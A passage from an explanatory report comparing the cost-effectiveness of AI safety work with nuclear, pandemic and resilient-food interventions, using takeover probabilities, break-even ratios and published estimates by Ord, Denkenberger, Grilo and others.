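It also adjusts the effects for different attitudes to risk. The fund's own recommendation combines 14 *worldviews*, each a set of moral and empirical beliefs with its own weights. Five of these, with 30% of the credence in total, give no weight to anything more than 100 years away.

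The estimates for catastrophic risk funds mostly follow the time-of-perils hypothesis, which puts nearly all of the funds' expected benefit in the last period. Suppose a nuclear fund does 1 unit of good in the next 500 years and 1,000 units in the last period, after that (these numbers are invented). If the earlier periods count in full, the fund scores 1 when the last period has a weight of zero and 11 when it has a weight of 1%. The AI discount lowers these scores to 0.6 and 6.6, a much smaller change than the one from raising the last period's weight from zero to 1%.

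Attitudes to risk also limit how much goes to AI. A worldview that gives little weight to long shots, or heavy weight to any chance of making things worse, will not favour AI projects merely because the alternatives have become less effective. Each fund also does less good with each additional dollar, so money spreads across funds even under a worldview that favours AI work.

One user told Rethink Priorities that the quiz's question about AI was baffling. A quick reader might think 0% meant that reducing AI risk had no value, when it actually meant giving AI work no extra priority, and it was unclear what 20% or 50% would mean.

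A larger problem is that no single discount is right for interventions that last for different lengths of time. The running example gives a 50% chance to aligned AI in 5 years, 30% to a transition in 50 years and 20% to takeover. Suppose the arrival of AI removes each hazard, takeover leaves nothing of value, and the other two futures are equally good. The three interventions that start working immediately would then need very different discounts.

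| Intervention | Share kept if aligned AI comes in 5 years | Share kept if the transition comes in 50 years | Discount across all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic stockpile, 5 years | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Arsenal reductions, 20 years | 25% | 100% | 58% |
| Asteroid defence, 1,000 years | 0.5% | 5% | 98% |

A flat 40% discount is too large for the stockpile and too small for the other two. The team recognises much of this, and may separate the chance that AI makes work less effective from the chance that AI wipes out its effect, and let both vary over time. It may also give nuclear and biological work their own discounts, because these risks interact with AI directly. For example, some AI disasters could involve engineered pandemics, so protective equipment might become more useful as AI advances.

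## When non-AI work beats AI safety work

The 40% discount in Donor Compass is an estimate of how much AI reduces the value of nuclear and biological work. Whether AI safety work does more good per dollar than that work depends on the benefits and costs of each kind of risk reduction.

### The break-even condition

In the running example, the future is worth 1 under aligned superintelligence and 0 after a takeover. On this scale, a nuclear programme that cuts the yearly hazard by 10% is worth 0.00014. Safety work does as much good if it moves 0.014 percentage points of probability from takeover to aligned superintelligence, which is 0.07% of the example's 20% takeover risk.

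A 10% cut in takeover risk would move 2 percentage points and be worth 0.02, which is 143 times 0.00014. A dollar therefore does equal good in both fields if a 10% cut in the nuclear hazard costs 143 times less than a 10% cut in takeover risk. For small cuts in general, the break-even condition is

(cost of cutting takeover risk by 1%) ÷ (cost of cutting the other hazard by 1%) = (value of cutting takeover risk by 1%) ÷ (value of cutting the other hazard by 1%).

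Non-AI work beats AI safety work if the left side is larger. The relevant cost is that of the next 1%, not the average so far, so a particular project may still beat AI safety work even if its field as a whole does not.

The threshold of 143 depends on several assumptions. If AI makes the hazard in the aligned branch five times as high, the nuclear cut has to be only about 59 times cheaper. If safety work turns takeovers into delays, for example because a government stops a dangerous project, each prevented takeover gains 0.3 instead of 1, and the threshold falls to 43. If the takeover world is as bad as the aligned future is good, the threshold rises to 333.

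### Why a large risk counts for more than its size

Toby Ord explains in an appendix to *The Precipice* that removing the larger of two risks can be disproportionately more valuable than removing the smaller. Suppose humanity faces two independent risks, one of 90% and one of 10%. It survives both with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%, so the total risk is 91%. Removing the 10% risk lowers the total to 90%, a gain of 1 percentage point. Removing the 90% risk lowers the total to 10%, a gain of 81 points, which is 81 times as much for a risk only nine times as large.

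The reason is that most of the worlds saved from the smaller risk are then lost to the larger one, while most of the worlds saved from the larger risk survive. If the risks are a and b, removing a gains a(1 − b) and removing b gains b(1 − a). The ratio between them is

[a/(1 − a)] ÷ [b/(1 − b)],

which is the ratio of the odds of the two disasters, not of their probabilities. The same ratio applies if we halve each risk, or cut each by a tenth.

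For small risks, odds and probabilities are nearly equal, so the effect is slight. On Ord's estimates of 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war, cutting AI risk by a given proportion is worth 111 times as much as cutting nuclear risk by the same proportion, instead of 100 times. The effect is much larger if takeover is likely. The next table gives the break-even ratio for different probabilities of takeover, with the aligned and delay scenarios kept in their original ratio of 5 to 3.

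| Probability of takeover | Running example | AI raises the hazard fivefold in the aligned branch | Ord's estimate of nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 2.4 | 115 |
| 10% | 63 | 26 | 1,300 |
| 20% | 143 | 59 | 2,900 |
| 50% | 570 | 235 | 11,000 |
| 90% | 5,100 | 2,100 | 103,000 |

If the chance of takeover rises from 10% to 90%, as in Ord's example, takeover becomes nine times as likely, but the threshold for preferring non-AI work rises 81-fold. Someone who puts takeover at 1% should prefer a nuclear programme to AI safety work if the programme is just 10 times cheaper per proportional cut in risk, at least with the hazard in the running example.

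The same arithmetic means that each kind of work makes the other more valuable. In Ord's example, removing the 10% risk gains 1 point if the 90% risk remains and 10 points if the 90% risk is already gone. Removing the 90% risk gains 81 points if the 10% risk remains and 90 if it is already gone. Removing both gains 91 points, which is 9 more than the 82 points from adding the gains of removing each risk while the other remains.

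In the running example, the extra gain is small, but it matters much more for the nuclear programme than for the safety work. If safety work halved the risk of takeover and all of the probability removed went to aligned superintelligence, the nuclear programme would be worth 0.00015 instead of 0.00014, a rise of about 7%. Good news about alignment is therefore a reason to think better of nuclear work. The nuclear programme adds the same 0.00001 to the value of the safety work, because slightly more worlds survive long enough to benefit from it. But halving the takeover risk is worth about 0.1, so this is a rise of only 0.01%, and good news about nuclear war hardly affects the case for alignment work.

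### Why catastrophes cannot be ranked one at a time

Economists have found a different kind of dependence between catastrophes. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), Martin and Pindyck asked which disasters a society should avert if it faces several. The disasters they considered reduce consumption but kill no one, and they measured the benefit of averting one as the largest share of consumption that society would give up to avert it.

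In the simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen later, and each would halve consumption. Society would give up 33% of its consumption, now and later, to avert one if it were the only danger. It would give up 40% if the other were still coming, because a further loss hurts people more when they are poorer. It would give up 60% to avert both, rather than 80%, because the first sacrifice makes the second more painful.

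Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Since 40% is more than 35%, both projects pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But society does best by averting only one, and either will do. If only one catastrophe had threatened, averting it wouldn't have been worth the cost.

Choosing the best project first and then the next best can also fail. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes. Averting the first costs 33% of consumption and is worth 50%, while averting each of the others costs 20% and is worth 37.5%. A society that could avert only one should choose the first, but one that could avert any number should avert only the second and third. The only method that always works is to compare every possible combination.

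They also made rough estimates for seven real dangers, including pandemics, nuclear terrorism and climate change. With moderate risk aversion, society should avert all but a climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With high risk aversion, it should avert a climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes.

Two parts of this model need care when applied to extinction. First, background risk has the opposite effect. If people are sufficiently risk-averse, a second catastrophe makes averting the first more valuable, because survivors will be poorer and need what they have left. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2019) extended the approach to disasters that kill people, and found that pandemic risk and the risk of economic collapse each make society willing to pay more to reduce the other. This reasoning depends on there being survivors, so it fits most pandemics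 but not an AI takeover that kills everyone.

The second is that their strangest results come from projects large enough to make a whole society poorer. A charity that spends $100 million doesn't do that, so it can compare its next project in each field using the break-even condition. A government that considers spending several per cent of national income on AI safety can't make that decision separately from decisions about its other defences.

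### Resilient foods against AI safety

The most detailed published comparison of AI safety with a non-AI project is about *resilient foods*, which are foods that people could produce with little sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from wood fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. A full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could put enough smoke into the atmosphere to block much of the sunlight for 5 to 10 years. The world stores about half a year's food, and by one estimate about 90% of those who survived the war itself would starve.

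In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) estimated how much of humanity's long-term future each dollar saves when spent on research and planning for resilient foods, or on AI safety. For the foods, they multiplied the yearly chance of a catastrophe by the number of years preparation would stay useful, the share of the future the catastrophe would destroy, and the share of that loss preparation would prevent, then divided by the cost. They drew the inputs at random thousands of times, as the cross-cause model does.

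They ran two versions. One uses a survey of researchers for the most speculative inputs, and the other uses the judgement of Anders Sandberg, one of the four authors. The table gives the average inputs.

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of the long-term future lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Yearly chance of losing about 10% of world food production | 3% | 0.9% |
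| Share of the long-term future lost in such a shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of the loss from nuclear war that preparation prevents | 30% | 20% |
| Years that preparation stays useful | 20 | about 75 |
| Cost of preparation | $80 million | $40 million |

For AI, they adapted an earlier model by the Oxford Prioritisation Project and two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Its average inputs imply about a 5% chance that AI will destroy the future. They assumed that about 500 people would be working on safety by the time dangerous systems arrived, that each career would cost $6 million, and that doubling this work would prevent another 3% of the bad outcomes.

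| Money for resilient foods | Survey version: good done relative to AI safety, and confidence that foods do more | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 400 times, 98% | 100 times, 99% |
| The average dollar | 20 times, 92% | 10 times, 97% |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times, 84% | 4 times, 93% |

The next dollar spent on foods does best because each further dollar is assumed to do less good in proportion to what people have already spent. Less than $1 million had gone directly to work on foods, and it was compared with AI safety after the first $3 billion. By the survey version's figures, foods would keep beating AI safety until total spending on them reached about $600 million, if the pattern continued.

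The percentages measure confidence within the model, which falls far short of confidence that foods are really the better choice. Denkenberger and colleagues warn that uncertainty about theory and the model's structure is very large. To reverse the result for the next dollar, they had to set three inputs to pessimistic values at once in the survey version, and five in Sandberg's. They call this robust, but one belief can easily make several inputs pessimistic. For example, someone who thinks people would cope well with a nuclear winter will expect less lasting harm from it and less benefit from preparing. The test also varied only the food inputs and left the AI inputs unchanged.

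The survey is weak evidence. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which promotes resilient foods, sent it to 32 researchers. Eight replied, including two of the paper's authors, and four of the replies came from people affiliated with ALLFED. The 13% loss from a modest food shortfall is over 400 times Sandberg's figure, and it matters especially because such shortfalls account for about half of resilient foods' value in the survey version.

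The comparison also accounts only roughly for AI timelines. Denkenberger and colleagues recognise that resilient foods would stop being useful once advanced AI arrived, but they assume average useful lives of 20 and 75 years. With the arrival dates in the running example, preparation assumed to last 20 years would be useful for 9.5 years on average, and preparation assumed to last 75 years for 18.5. The average dollar spent on resilient foods would then do about 10 times as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety in the survey version, and 2.5 times as much in Sandberg's. Denkenberger and colleagues also calculated the two risks separately, though a nuclear war could prevent anyone from building advanced AI.

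Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues reached a less decisive result in a companion study of disasters that disable electricity and industry, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*. They had only 50 to 88% confidence that spending about $40 million on interventions for such disasters would do more good than AI safety work. They also concluded that AI safety was more important overall and should receive more money in total. This is consistent with the food result, since a small, neglected field can be the best use of the next million dollars but not of the next billion.

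### How far the extinction estimate moves the answer

The comparison depends heavily on how much of the future a nuclear war would destroy. In the survey version, war has a 0.6% chance of happening each year and would destroy 42% of the future, so the expected loss is 0.25% of the future a year. Ord's estimate of a 0.1% existential risk from nuclear war over a century works out to about 0.001% a year, or 250 times less. Sandberg's figures imply 0.035% a year, 35 times Ord's estimate.

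If we use Ord's nuclear figure and ignore the milder food shortfalls, the average dollar spent on resilient foods does about 0.04 times as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety in the survey version, and 0.3 times as much in Sandberg's. The next dollar does about 0.8 and 3 times as much. The resilient foods programme as a whole therefore goes from clearly better to clearly worse than AI safety, while the next dollar spent on it does roughly as much good as one spent on AI safety. Using Ord's 10% for AI as well, instead of the model's 5%, would roughly halve these figures.

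This gap is partly because the survey, unlike Ord, also included partial losses, such as a postwar world that has worse values and might build them into its AI. Such losses could be important, but they are even harder to estimate than extinction.

Vasco Grilo, an ALLFED contractor giving his own views, put the risk of human extinction from nuclear war at 5.93 in a trillion per year between 2025 and 2050, about 1.7 million times lower than Ord's yearly figure. With his estimate and the running example's other inputs, nuclear work would have to be almost 5 billion times cheaper than AI safety work per proportional cut in risk to beat it.

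He combined two estimates. One is a prior of about 6 in 100 trillion, based on how many people have died in past wars. The other multiplies three probabilities:

1. A nuclear weapon explodes in war in a given year: 1.31%, from forecasts on Metaculus.
2. The resulting smoke leaves the world with too little food: 4.22%. Grilo simulated the number of explosions, how many would hit cities and how much soot they would produce. He assumed that the world could feed itself unless more than 84 million tonnes of soot reached the upper atmosphere.
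3. The food shortage leads to human extinction: 1 in a million.

These give 5.5 in 10 billion a year. Grilo then took the geometric mean of the two estimates, which is the square root of their product.

The third probability accounts for most of Grilo's disagreement with Ord. Grilo's first two steps imply a 0.055% chance each year of a nuclear war that leaves the world short of food. If all of Ord's risk came through such shortages, about 1.8% of them would have to end in existential catastrophe. That is 18,000 times Grilo's estimate of 1 in a million. The remaining factor of 93 comes from averaging with the prior.

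Grilo chose 1 in a million because mammal species typically last about a million years. But that is a rate for ordinary years, so it is weak evidence about a famine after a nuclear war. He has better reasons to expect survivors. Food would be unequally distributed, so some people would have enough even if the average person didn't. One study found that in the second year of a very severe nuclear winter, Australia's production of its main crops and sea fish would be 24% above normal. Luke Oman, who helped write a well-known study of nuclear winter, guessed that the chance of extinction after 150 million tonnes of soot was 0.001% to 0.01%. Grilo considers this compatible with his own figure, which applies to less soot. But using Oman's range in the third step would make the result of the three-step calculation 10 to 100 times higher.

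Ord's risk estimate also includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers, while Grilo estimated only the risk of near-term extinction. Grilo guesses that recovery from a collapse would be extremely likely. He notes that the largest nuclear first strike could destroy an area about 70% the size of Portugal, or 3.4% of the world's urban area. It therefore seems implausible that a strike would directly destroy civilisation everywhere, but this leaves open whether the famine and the breakdown of trade would do lasting damage.

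His way of combining the two estimates is also questionable. Someone who thinks they are equally likely to be right should take their ordinary average, which is 47 times Grilo's answer. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks Grilo is 99% likely to be right and Ord 1% likely should use a risk of about 1 in 10 million a year. That is 17,000 times Grilo's figure, and it lowers the break-even ratio from 5 billion to about 290,000. Grilo anticipated the objection that such tiny numbers mostly reflect confidence in the model. He replied that the history of war makes extinction look astronomically unlikely, and that estimates of extreme risks usually fall when people examine them closely. Even so, keeping the figure near 6 in a trillion requires almost complete confidence that everyone with a much higher estimate is wrong.

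The lower estimate still weakens the case for nuclear work aimed at the far future. A ratio of 290,000 is about 2,000 times the one in the running example. Even a ratio of 2,900, which uses Ord's figure in full, is hard for most nuclear projects to meet.

The extinction estimate matters much less to someone who counts only people alive today. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 at 1.83%, and the chance of one caused by AI at 0.73%. If each catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, a proportional cut in nuclear risk would save 2.5 times as many lives as the same cut in AI risk. Counting everyone who would die in an extinction lowers that ratio to about two. Nuclear work could then cost up to about twice as much as AI work for the same proportional cut and still save as many lives per dollar.

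Grilo recommends judging nuclear projects by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research estimated that lobbying to limit nuclear arsenals does over 5,000 times as much good as GiveWell's top charities. Grilo guesses the true figure is a hundredth of that, which would still make the lobbying 50 times as good. The centre estimated that a pilot study of a resilient food would do only 14 times as much good as those charities. Grilo thinks improving food distribution would save lives more cheaply than building new food industries.

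### What does it cost to lower takeover risk?

The break-even condition also depends on the cost of reducing AI risk, and published estimates of that cost differ even more than most of the risk estimates. With the average inputs that Denkenberger and colleagues used, one more safety researcher removes about 0.02% of AI risk over a career that costs $6 million, assuming each new researcher draws others into the field. A 1% cut in AI risk then costs about $310 million. But they estimate that doubling all safety work would prevent between 0.1% and 10% of the bad outcomes, so the cost could easily be 10 times higher or several times lower.

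Clatterbuck's range for an effective existential risk project is 0.1 to 10 basis points of risk removed per billion dollars. This implies a second price of $10 billion to $1 trillion for removing one percentage point of risk.

In the main case of *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025), AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in about ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Jones calculated that a country should spend 15.8% of its income on reducing the risk every year until then, even if it gives no weight to future generations. The share is this high because US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's income per head.

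That answer depends on Jones's assumption about how well the spending works. In his main case, spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the removable risk, or a quarter of the total. The first 1% cut in risk would then cost about 3% of a year's income, which is over $800 billion for the United States and about 2,700 times the price implied by the food comparison. Jones also tried many other values, and found that a country should spend nothing if the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

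The table applies these prices to the nuclear programme in the running example, which does as much good as removing 0.07% of the takeover risk. With Ord's estimate of nuclear risk, each threshold is 20 times lower.

| Price of AI safety | The programme wins if it costs less than | With Ord's nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| Denkenberger and colleagues, average inputs | $22 million | $1.1 million |
| Clatterbuck's range | $140 million to $14 billion | $7 million to $700 million |
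| Jones, main case | about $60 billion | about $3 billion |

In the survey version of the food comparison, preventing 30% of the harm from nuclear war costs an estimated $80 million, or roughly $27 million for 10%. If such preparation lasted until the AI transition, it would be slightly worse than AI safety work in the first row and better in the other two. With Ord's estimate of nuclear risk, it would be much worse in the first row, much better in the third, and could be better or worse in the second.

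We can check relative prices indirectly by comparing total spending. If each doubling of a field's budget removes the same fraction of its risk, and that fraction is similar for nuclear and AI risk, the cost of the next 1% cut is proportional to what the field already spends. Grilo estimated that the world spent about $4 billion on reducing nuclear risk in 2020 and $114 million on AI safety research in 2023. By this measure, cutting nuclear risk by another 1% costs about 35 times as much as cutting AI risk by another 1%. In the running example, it has to cost 1/143 as much to break even, so nuclear work as a whole would miss break-even by a factor of about 5,000.

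The calculation is crude, since most of the nuclear money comes from governments, and much of it might do little to prevent extinction. But it suggests that a non-AI project is most likely to beat AI safety work when it is neglected. Denkenberger and his co-authors estimated that less than $1 million had gone directly to resilient foods, while billions went to preventing war. Other neglected defences would also compare well with well-funded ones, provided that they work soon enough to matter before the AI transition.
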